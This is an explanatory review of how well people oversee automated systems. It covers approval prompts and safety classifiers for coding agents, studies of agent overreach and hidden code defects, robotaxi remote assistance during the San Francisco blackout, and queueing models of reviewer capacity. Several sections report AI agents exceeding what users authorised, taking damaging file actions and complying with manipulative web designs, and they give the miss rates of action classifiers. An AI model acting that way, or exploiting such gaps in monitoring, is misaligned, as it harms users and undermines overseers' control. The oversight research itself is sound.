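Most of these trials counted alarms, and few tested whether nurses responded better to the ones that remained. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* found a modest improvement after intensive care nurses received a manual on handling alarms. The share of alarms they handled effectively, by checking the alarm and then treating the cause or telling a doctor, rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. This suggests training can help, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that other changes on the unit caused the improvement.

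*Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (Ron, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) studied two intensive care units in Israel that let nurses set alarm limits, previously the doctors' job. In the children's unit, the share of monitor alarms that got any visible reaction rose from 65% to 69%, which could easily be chance. According to the abstract, the share in the adult unit stayed at 50%, but the detailed results show a significant fall from 64% to 45%.

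That fall is surprising if false alarms are the main reason people stop responding, because the adult unit's alarms had also fallen, from about 23 per half-hour observation session before the new policy to 11 afterwards. However, the two sets of observations were more than a year and a half apart, and only 17% of the unit's nurses said they regularly set the limits themselves. The policy may therefore have had little to do with either fall.

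In *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) reviewed more recent work and still found little direct evidence that alarm management makes patients safer. They also found no evidence that combining several measures works better than using one.

A company that halves its approval requests can't assume that its reviewers will catch more of the dangerous ones. It could test this by planting the same fake dangerous requests before and after the change and counting how many the reviewers refuse. Even if they catch no more than before, removing a useless alarm is worthwhile if it saves time and hides nothing important.

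## Do people catch dangerous actions when an AI agent asks for approval?

The AI company Anthropic has planted fake dangerous requests in its coding agent, Claude Code, to see how many people refuse them. By default, Claude Code asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

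They refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to an *approval classifier*, a language model that checks an agent's actions before they run and blocks those that look dangerous. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that it allowed. The other two counts follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
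|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

On these figures, adding human approval to the classifier would have stopped almost no additional commands. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they did worst on the commands where a second check would have been most useful.

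Asking a person to confirm the classifier's decisions could do harm. If the classifier had passed its 937 suspicious commands to the testers as ordinary prompts, and they had given the same answers, 800 of them would have run. People might look more carefully at a prompt that carries a warning. Claude Code usually blocks the action instead, and the agent then finds a safer way to continue or asks the user directly. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

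### Tired reviewers and fresh ones

Early in a session, the testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This is more direct evidence of approval fatigue than the hospital studies provide for alarm fatigue, because the researchers knew that the testers should have refused every planted command.

The comparison may still exaggerate the effect. Testers who approve everything without reading get through prompts faster, so they may have been overrepresented among those who had already seen 50.

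Fatigue within the session also can't be the main problem, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. Frequent breaks might bring reviewers back to catching about 17%, which is still very poor. Some testers may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, and others may not have recognised the danger.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the results can't show whether a few people check carefully every time or everyone checks occasionally. If the same people are always careful, a company could use tests to choose its reviewers.

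### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the 97% figure as a sign that many users approve prompts reflexively.

They may well, but you can't tell from the approval rate alone, because most commands are safe. If one command in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of commands, only one percentage point less than someone who approves everything without reading it. The real users approved less than 99%.

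A reviewer can approve almost everything and still catch most dangerous actions, so the approval rate alone is a poor measure of how well it reviews. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI classifier that checks the actions of the company's coding agent, Codex. Of 10,000 actions in the paper's example, 9,280 stayed inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area that limits what the agent can damage. The other 720 needed approval, and the classifier approved 713 of them, or 99%. In a separate test with synthetic cases, it refused 90.3% of the actions in which an agent had gone too far.

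People's settings are better evidence that they are tired of being asked for approval. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 paper on agents that damage files, examined 290 accident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, actions ran with automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Six reports must have involved both problems. The counts cover only reported accidents, so they don't show how often automatic approval goes wrong. They do suggest that people can stop reviewing actions when a tool asks for approval too often.

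### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results when it announced the change they support. Its business benefits when agents run longer without interruption. This is a reason for other researchers to repeat the experiment, although a slightly favourable analysis could not produce a difference of 75 percentage points.

A bigger concern is that the testers were working outside their own codebases, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted something, and they were paid, which gave them a reason to finish quickly. Developers working on their own projects would probably refuse more than 13.6%. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care than usual. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because the setting was equally artificial throughout the session.

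The choice of commands may also have favoured the classifier. Its designers built it to block destructive and irreversible actions, and the experiment used clearly dangerous commands. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested an earlier version on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. Across 253 actions, the classifier missed 81% of those it should have stopped. They did not test people on the same actions, and people might also have missed most of them. But the result makes it risky to assume the classifier's 89% applies to less obvious dangers.

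Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, which uses the classifier.

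These sessions involved real work, but the two groups may not be comparable because users chose their own mode. The company had advised people working on high-stakes infrastructure to keep reviewing actions themselves, so the manual group may have included more sessions where an action could do serious damage.

The 6.3% and 2.4% are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so without the flagging rates they are weak evidence that either mode is safer. If, hypothetically, the safety systems flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto-mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would occur in 0.63 per 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 per 1,000 auto-mode sessions, giving auto mode the higher rate.

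### What the classifier misses

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March, it tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user had authorised. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

The classifier works in two steps. A fast filter leans towards blocking, and a slower check with more reasoning reviews whatever the filter stops. In tests on 10,000 ordinary actions, the second step reduced the share wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But adding it also meant that the system missed more dangerous actions than the filter alone, which had missed 6.6% of them.

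In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Users should judge this better, because they know what they meant. Some of the 52 cases were included in the test because an employee had refused the action, so people do sometimes stop real dangers. The set can't show how often, because nobody knows how many similar actions employees approved without noticing the danger.

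The company said in March that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". It repeated the advice in August, in the same article that reported how badly the testers had done. The advice is consistent with that result if careful review means spending several minutes on one important change, which the experiment did not test. The owner of the customer table should still check before the agent deletes it, but nobody should rely on that check if the owner has already answered dozens of other prompts that afternoon.

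Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that constant approval requests don't make people behave safely, but notes that the classifier let through 11% of the planted commands. Auto mode has spread quickly anyway. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new interactive sessions start in it on every plan.

### When the model flags an action and a person decides

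An independent experiment tested a setup in which a model flags suspicious actions and a person decides whether to allow them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

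One group had to approve every action. In the second, a model approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the user. People in the third group chose beforehand whether to set "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve everything | Model filters | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
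| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The model sent all seven overreach actions to the user, but people approved 46% of them. If the model had blocked all ten actions itself, it would have stopped every overreach action, but also three useful ones.

Filtering also did not make people more careful. Seven of the 10 prompts in the second group concerned overreach, compared with seven of 18 in the first. People in the second group spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8, but they blocked no more. They may have taken longer only because the model had removed the easy cases.

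Writing their own rules helped people even less, mostly because they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules instead of deciding in advance. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through, people had approved 133 when the assistant asked. Some had changed their minds and approved 24 of 56 actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

Some people in the rules group were added later, so assignment to the groups was not fully random. But among those randomly assigned at the start, the rules group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve or reject every action.

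People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a company can't use that feeling to judge whether its approval system works.

These participants blocked far more than Anthropic's testers, even though their agent's bad actions were subtler. They may have done so because they read descriptions in plain language, had no coding task to get back to, and saw overreach often, which makes it easier to notice than one dangerous command in a long session. Some of the overreach was barely harmful. In the first group, 88% of people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68% of the remaining overreach.

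Human refusal rates therefore depend heavily on the setting, and the 13.6% should not be treated as a fixed property of people.

### Checking what the agent has done

Other researchers have tested whether people notice mistakes in an agent's work, a related task that usually allows more time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

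The programmers fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Part of that difference is the time it takes to fix a defect once found, so it doesn't prove that five more minutes would have been enough for everyone.

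Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its checks, and 1 of 11 when a correct task had come between the failure and the defect. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and some tasks were harder than others, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. If the effect is real, a planted dangerous request might make a reviewer more careful for the next request or two, so a company would have to plant them often.

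A better display may make checking faster without making it more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, first watched 12 people use a web-browsing agent. People found the agent's detailed record of its steps long and repetitive. On a task comparing aquarium ticket prices, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not improve meaningfully. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Finding errors faster helps a reviewer who has only a minute, but a clear summary can also make a wrong answer look well supported.

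People catch some things that agents miss. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes already ticked to share personal data. The agents often failed to notice these designs, and even when they did notice, they sometimes went along with them to finish the task. With a person supervising, harmful designs were avoided more often in 14 of 16 tasks. However, the supervisors tended to look only at the parts of the page the agent was using, so they could miss problems elsewhere.

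### Plans and single commands

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

Users might scrutinize plans more than individual commands for several reasons. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they asked for. They review it only once, usually before the work begins, while they are still thinking about the task. Requests to approve commands come repeatedly and interrupt whatever the user has moved on to, and a command may be a line of code whose effect is hard to see.

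A plan can also show the user that commands that look acceptable on their own would together do something the user would refuse. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes approval screens that show how an action adds to the effects of earlier ones.

But the 39% doesn't measure how well people spot danger, for the same reason the 97% doesn't. Users may reject a safe plan because they would prefer a different approach, and sending it back is a normal way to improve it. To compare the two kinds of review fairly, researchers would have to hide the same dangerous action in some plans and some single prompts.

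The closest evidence comes from *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The agent took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not help people to the same extent in stopping such actions once they were visible. Reviewing a plan seems to work mainly by preventing problems early.

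An agent can also ask for approval at a few points during a task. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming at intermediate points instead of only at the end reduced task completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. This is probably because people caught errors before the agent had built more work on top of them. Faster completion doesn't show that people avoided more danger, but it does show that a well-placed question need not slow the work down.

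A plan also gives the database owner time to read it before the agent starts, when nothing is waiting for an answer. But it may leave out an important detail. The owner could approve a sensible plan such as "Delete tables that nothing has used for a year" without learning that the agent has overlooked the yearly tax report. Each table may still need its own check before the agent deletes it.

### Approving less and interrupting more

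Experienced Claude Code users are more likely to let the agent act without approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that they have moved from approving each action to stepping in when something needs correcting. That is plausible, because someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase as small.

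People also interrupt agents for reasons other than spotting a danger. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but the study did not measure how many dangerous actions people stopped or missed, so it can't show whether experienced users supervise better than Anthropic's testers did.

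At Anthropic, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People presumably had less to correct. Fewer interventions can mean a better agent or a less attentive user, and it's impossible to tell which from the count alone.

Interrupting an agent works best when mistakes unfold slowly. A developer who notices after ten minutes that the agent is rewriting the wrong file loses ten minutes of the agent's work. Interrupting doesn't work for an action that is over in a second and can't be undone. Such actions made up about 0.8% of the agent actions that Anthropic examined across its customers' software.

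## How many automated systems can one person answer for?

A reviewer who supervises one AI agent can deal with a request as soon as they notice it. If they supervise forty, the request may wait behind others. Response time then depends on how often the agents send requests and whether those requests tend to arrive at the same time. Companies that run driverless cars have had to deal with this problem at scale, so much of the evidence comes from them.

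### A queue with enough staff, and the same queue without

Suppose 100 driverless cars share four remote assistants, who answer questions such as whether a lane is closed. Each car sends a request about once every 20 minutes, which makes 5 requests a minute. An answer takes 30 seconds on average, so the four assistants can handle 8 requests a minute and are idle more than a third of the time.

Some requests still have to wait, because they arrive at random and several may come close together. The Erlang C formula, which the engineer A. K. Erlang developed for telephone exchanges, gives the probability that a new request finds everyone busy:

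$$P_{\text{wait}} = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!} + \dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}$$

Here $c$ is the number of assistants and $a$ is the average number busy, which is 5 requests a minute times half a minute each, or 2.5. The formula gives a 0.32 chance that a request has to wait, so about two-thirds of requests get an assistant at once. The mean wait is 0.32 divided by the spare capacity of 3 requests a minute, which is 0.107 minutes, or about 6 seconds.

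The wait grows slowly at first as requests become more frequent, and then very fast:

| Requests per minute | Share of time assistants are busy | Mean wait before an answer begins |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 6 s |
| 6 | 75% | 15 s |
| 7 | 88% | 44 s |
| 7.5 | 94% | 104 s |

Sharing the assistants greatly shortens the wait. If each assistant looked after 25 cars of their own, the mean wait at 5 requests a minute would be 50 seconds instead of 6, because a car could be waiting for its own assistant while another assistant was idle.

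Suppose something changes on the roads, and every car needs to send another request after two minutes of driving. If answers came without a wait, the cars would send 40 requests a minute. The staff can still clear only 8 a minute, so the Erlang formula no longer applies.

Little's law does. It holds that the average number of things in a system equals the rate at which they pass through it multiplied by the average time each spends there. All 100 cars are now going round a cycle of driving, waiting and getting an answer, and 8 of them complete it each minute:

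$$100 = 8 \times T, \qquad T = 12.5 \text{ minutes}$$

A car drives for two of those minutes, so it gets its answer 10.5 minutes after requesting it. At any moment, about 16 cars are driving, 4 are getting an answer and 80 are stopped and waiting. Demand has risen eightfold, but the wait has grown more than ninetyfold. The company would need over 20 assistants to bring the wait back to a few seconds, and it would need them quickly because most of the cars would be waiting within about five minutes.

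### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm it is safe to go. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. The delayed answers added to the congestion.

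In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that some lights were out from noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and at 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and someone had to retrieve it after the rest.

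Some of the 1,593 stops had causes other than late answers, such as ordinary traffic jams. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported them as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure is a count of stops, not cars.

In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), city agencies counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven of them, and a car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes by blocking its way. The backlog can't explain every incident, since a Waymo car was already obstructing fire crews at the substation soon after 2:18 pm, well before the surge.

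Emergency dispatchers who wanted cars moved had to wait in a second queue, for Waymo's first responder hotline. They called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. During an earlier emergency in the same city, in June 2025, five calls totalling 38 minutes had brought no effective response.

The published figures don't show whether Waymo had too few people. The 7,000 crossings average about 19 a minute over the six hours from noon. If every crossing had needed a 30-second answer, ten assistants working without a break could have handled them all, and Waymo had about 70 on duty two months later. So the requests may have bunched together or taken much longer than 30 seconds, or some cars may have sent repeated requests. Waymo has not published the number of requests or how long they waited for an answer.

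Poor handling of the queue is another possible cause, as Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. An inadequate system for sorting and assigning requests can make delays grow beyond what the shortage of staff would produce. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and when that happens, the order in which the cars get answers matters. The worked example of a queue assumes that waiting cars block no one, but a real waiting car can block a lane and cause another request.

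Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The timing supports this, since Waymo detected dark signals five hours before the surge and then took almost an hour to suspend the service after requests began to climb.

Waymo has since made changes that reduce the demand on its assistants. Staff now get an alert when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase, and they can mark a region as blacked out so cars there send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company also described a system for prioritising problems and more training for hotline staff, but it would not say how many cars each assistant serves.

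In California, companies must respond to first responders' hotline calls within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The 30-second limit applies only to calls from emergency workers, so a car's own request can still wait much longer.

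### Why the average load misleads

The Erlang formula assumes that requests are independent, meaning that a request from one car doesn't make a request from another more likely. Power cuts, floods, road closures and faulty software updates break that assumption.

If all 100 cars in the example asked for help at the same moment once a day, answering them would take 50 minutes of work in total, less than 1% of the time that four people on duty around the clock have available. A manager who looked only at daily workload would hardly notice, but the last cars would wait 12 minutes for an assistant and the average car six.

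Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied how to staff a remote support centre when work arrives in large batches. Each batch comes from a single car. As the car approaches an uncertain situation, software simulates many ways the next moments could go and sends each to a different person, so that the car has an answer ready whichever one occurs. They show that the backlog jumps when each batch arrives, then drains at a rate that depends on capacity. They still find remote support much more efficient than a safety driver in every car.

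Researchers who train robots have noted the same limitation of averages. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help one robot needed on four tasks and estimated that a person responsible for ten robots would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. The paper warns that these averages put no upper limit on the number of simultaneous alerts or on waiting times.

A company can respond to a surge in work for its remote staff by running fewer cars as well as by adding people. The robotaxi company Zoox told the US Senate that it monitors in real time how busy its remote staff are. If necessary, it makes fewer cars available, brings in more staff or moves work to another centre.

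### What robotaxi companies disclose

Zoox's letter was one of seven that companies sent to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Markey published them in one file, which opens with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators*). The best public figures on that still come from Cruise, a robotaxi company that released some in 2023 after press reports about its remote staff. Gizmodo collected them in *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*. Waymo (2026) gives the size of Waymo's fleet and the number of assistants on duty.

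| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars per remote assistant on duty | 15–20 | about 43 |
| How often a car asks for help | every 4–5 miles | not disclosed |
| Share of driving time with help in session | 2–4% | not disclosed |
| Time to an answer | seconds for many simple confirmations | "a matter of seconds" on average |

The first row is an imperfect comparison because Waymo's figure covers its whole fleet of about 3,000 cars, including parked ones. By November 2026 the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo would need about 105 assistants to keep the same ratio.

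Cruise's figures imply that its assistants were fairly busy. Fifteen cars that each need help 2% of the time occupy one person for 30% of the day, and twenty cars at 4% occupy them for 80%. The true load was probably lower. Teslarati's *Cruise CEO explains robotaxi fleet's human remote assistance system* quotes Cruise's chief executive as saying that the car itself resolved many requests before anyone looked at them. Waymo says the same of the vast majority of its requests.

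Waymo's average of "a matter of seconds" could be accurate and still barely reflect any long waits on a day like 20 December. Its cars drive about 4 million miles a week and would send roughly 900,000 requests in that time if they asked for help as often as Cruise's did. Even if all 1,593 long stops in San Francisco had been ten-minute waits for an assistant, they would have raised that week's average by only about one second. A regulator would learn more from the longest waits in the worst hour of the year than from the average.

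Markey's report discusses at length the latency, or signal travel time, between the car and the assistant. Waymo puts this at 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. The difference would matter if Waymo's assistants steered the cars remotely, but they don't, and it is negligible for a car that has already waited two minutes for an assistant to become free.

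Remote assistants can make mistakes as well as respond slowly. Markey's report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo measures its assistants on both correctness and handling time, and in a surge, improving one can worsen the other.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers have a simple formula for the number of machines that one person can run. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from *neglect time*, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. *Interaction time* is how long the person then needs to get it going again. If these are $NT$ and $IT$, the number of robots, or *fan-out*, is

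$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT + IT}{IT}$$

A robot that works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help takes up a tenth of a person's time, so one person can run ten such robots, a fan-out of ten. For the cars in the worked queue, fan-out is about 40 on a normal day and 5 after the roads change. After the change, four assistants can therefore serve only 20 of the 100 cars without a backlog.

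The formula explains why staffing differs so much between services. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) modelled trucks that people drive remotely, where each interaction lasts for a whole stretch of road. With one operator for every 1.7 trucks, the trucks ran almost without delay, but losses rose steeply with fewer operators. Waymo can have 43 cars per assistant because most of its interactions last seconds.

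More capable machines also raise fan-out. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) measured a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan its own actions and 1.66 for one that could not. Both are far below the figures for robotaxis.

Experiments suggest that giving one person more robots eventually stops helping much. In Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, people assigned goals to simulated robots. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), adding robots beyond about eight brought little improvement in their experiments. Olsen and Wood expected the limit to depend heavily on the task.

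### Correcting for waiting

Fan-out is too optimistic as a staffing rule because it keeps the person busy every minute. That works only if each robot needs help just as the person finishes with the previous one. If the times vary at random, ten of the nine-minute robots would each wait an average of two minutes for their one minute of help. With five robots, the wait would be about half a minute.

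Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the formula for people who supervise several drones. They distinguish three sources of delay. The operator needs time to get back into a drone's situation and work out what to do, the drone may have to queue while the operator deals with others, and the operator may not notice straight away that it needs attention. If $WT$ is the total waiting time, then

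$$\text{fan-out} = 1 + \frac{NT}{IT + WT}$$

A two-minute wait reduces the number of nine-minute robots one person can handle from ten to four. But four robots would not have to wait that long, so a planner has to recalculate the wait for each number of robots. The number used to calculate the wait matches the number one person can handle at about six.

In a simulation of drone operators, the time drones spent waiting for attention cut the predicted number that one operator could handle by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from operators failing to notice that a drone needed them, which a model of queues alone would leave out. Even with a high level of automation, where the operator stepped in only for exceptions, this kind of delay lowered the number by 36%.

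The corrected formula is a cautious planning rule rather than a hard limit. While one drone waits, the operator is doing useful work on another, so only the drone loses time. A wait that does little harm may be worth accepting, as when a truck has slack in its schedule. In the truck simulation, labour savings rose from 40% to 47% when the company accepted some delay.

### The cost of switching

Every time a reviewer moves from one system to another, they have to remember or find out what the second one was doing. This takes time even if the question is easy, and it uses the same capacity as answering.

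When a team is busy, a little extra time spent switching between cars can make waits much longer. Suppose the four assistants in the first example need an extra 15 seconds to understand each car's surroundings, so that each request takes 45 seconds instead of 30. If the cars still send 5 requests a minute, the assistants are busy 94% of the time, and the mean wait rises from 6 seconds to more than two and a half minutes.

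Anything that shortens the operator's reorientation helps every system in the queue, and so does reducing the number of requests. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) describes a large team of robots for which one operator had become the bottleneck. Each robot could decide whether its problem was worth joining the queue for.

### Running several coding agents

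The same arithmetic applies to a developer running several coding agents at once. Most deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey needed human intervention within ten steps. If ten steps take five minutes, neglect time is five minutes, and fan-out depends on how long the developer spends on each request.

A developer who checks each request for four and a half minutes, as the owner of the customer table should, can run two agents, while one who spends 12 seconds can run 26. But people in Yan's experiment who spent about 12 seconds on each prompt approved nearly half of the overreach. So someone who reports running twenty agents alone either gets few requests from them or barely checks the requests.

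Time spent switching between agents most affects the developer who answers quickly. If it takes half a minute to recall what an agent was working on, that developer can run eight agents instead of 26, while the careful developer can still run two. A screen that speeds up this recall would therefore help a lot with quick confirmations and much less with decisions that need investigation.

Both developers benefit when agents run longer between requests. Interventions per session at Anthropic fell by about 40% in late 2025. If sessions stayed the same length, a developer there could have run more agents without spending less time on each request.

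Coding agents can also all ask questions at once. A developer who starts ten similar tasks together will probably get the first questions together too. *Reverse to Advance* proposes staggering robots' work to avoid this, but did not test how much it helps. Staggering doesn't help when the requests share a cause, such as an expired password that locks every agent out of the database. The owner then gets a request from every agent while trying to fix the password. One answer could settle them all if the software grouped them as one question, much as Waymo can now mark a whole area as blacked out.

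## When should an agent ask, and can it keep working meanwhile?

An agent can't ask about everything it is unsure of when other agents need the same person's attention. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a simple rule for when to ask, using a Microsoft program called LookOut. LookOut read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to open the calendar to schedule a meeting. It did nothing if the probability was low, opened the calendar if it was high, and asked the user if it was in between. The two thresholds depend on how bad each mistake would be and how annoying the question is.

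To apply the rule to the customer table, suppose that deleting it costs $100,000 if it is in use, keeping it costs $50 if it is unused, and asking the owner takes $5 of their time. Let $u$ be the probability that the table is unused, and assume that the owner always answers correctly. Then deleting without asking costs $100,000 × (1 − $u$) on average, keeping the table without asking costs $50 × $u$ on average, and asking costs $5. Asking is cheapest when $u$ is between 10% and 99.995%.

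That leaves out the cost of waiting for the answer. If the agent's idle time while the owner is in a meeting costs the company another $60, asking costs $65 and is never the best option. The agent should then leave the table alone unless it is more than 99.95% sure that nothing uses it.

Horvitz considered timing mainly to avoid bothering the user. LookOut waited longer before interrupting someone who was reading a long email, and it dropped an unanswered question after a while. But his rule includes no penalty for a slow answer, and it covers only one program asking questions. With several agents, each question can also delay the answers to the others.

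### Search, ask or keep working

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (October 2026) models both delay and competition for the person. Each agent has a task with one missing fact, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. In each period, the agent can either search the records for the fact or do one unit of *independent work*, which is work that doesn't depend on the fact. It can also send the person a question and keep searching or working while it waits. In each period, the person is available with probability $a$ and answers at most one question. A task is finished when the agent has the fact and has done the independent work.

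There are four costs: $w$ per period for each unfinished task that has to wait, $c$ for each search, $\kappa$ for interrupting the person with a question, and $\eta$ for the time the person spends answering. If the agent finds the fact before the person answers, it withdraws the question and avoids $\eta$, but it has already incurred $\kappa$.

The agent doesn't know whether the records contain the fact. Let $p$ be the probability that they do, and $\alpha$ the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

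$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1 - p + p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

This falls with each failure, because a failed search is evidence that the fact isn't there.

Now take an agent that has finished its independent work and has a question open, in a period when the person is unavailable. It should search again if

$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c$$

A successful search saves the person's time, $\eta$, and the rest of the wait, which averages $1/a$ periods, each with a penalty of $w$. The left side is that saving multiplied by the chance of getting it.

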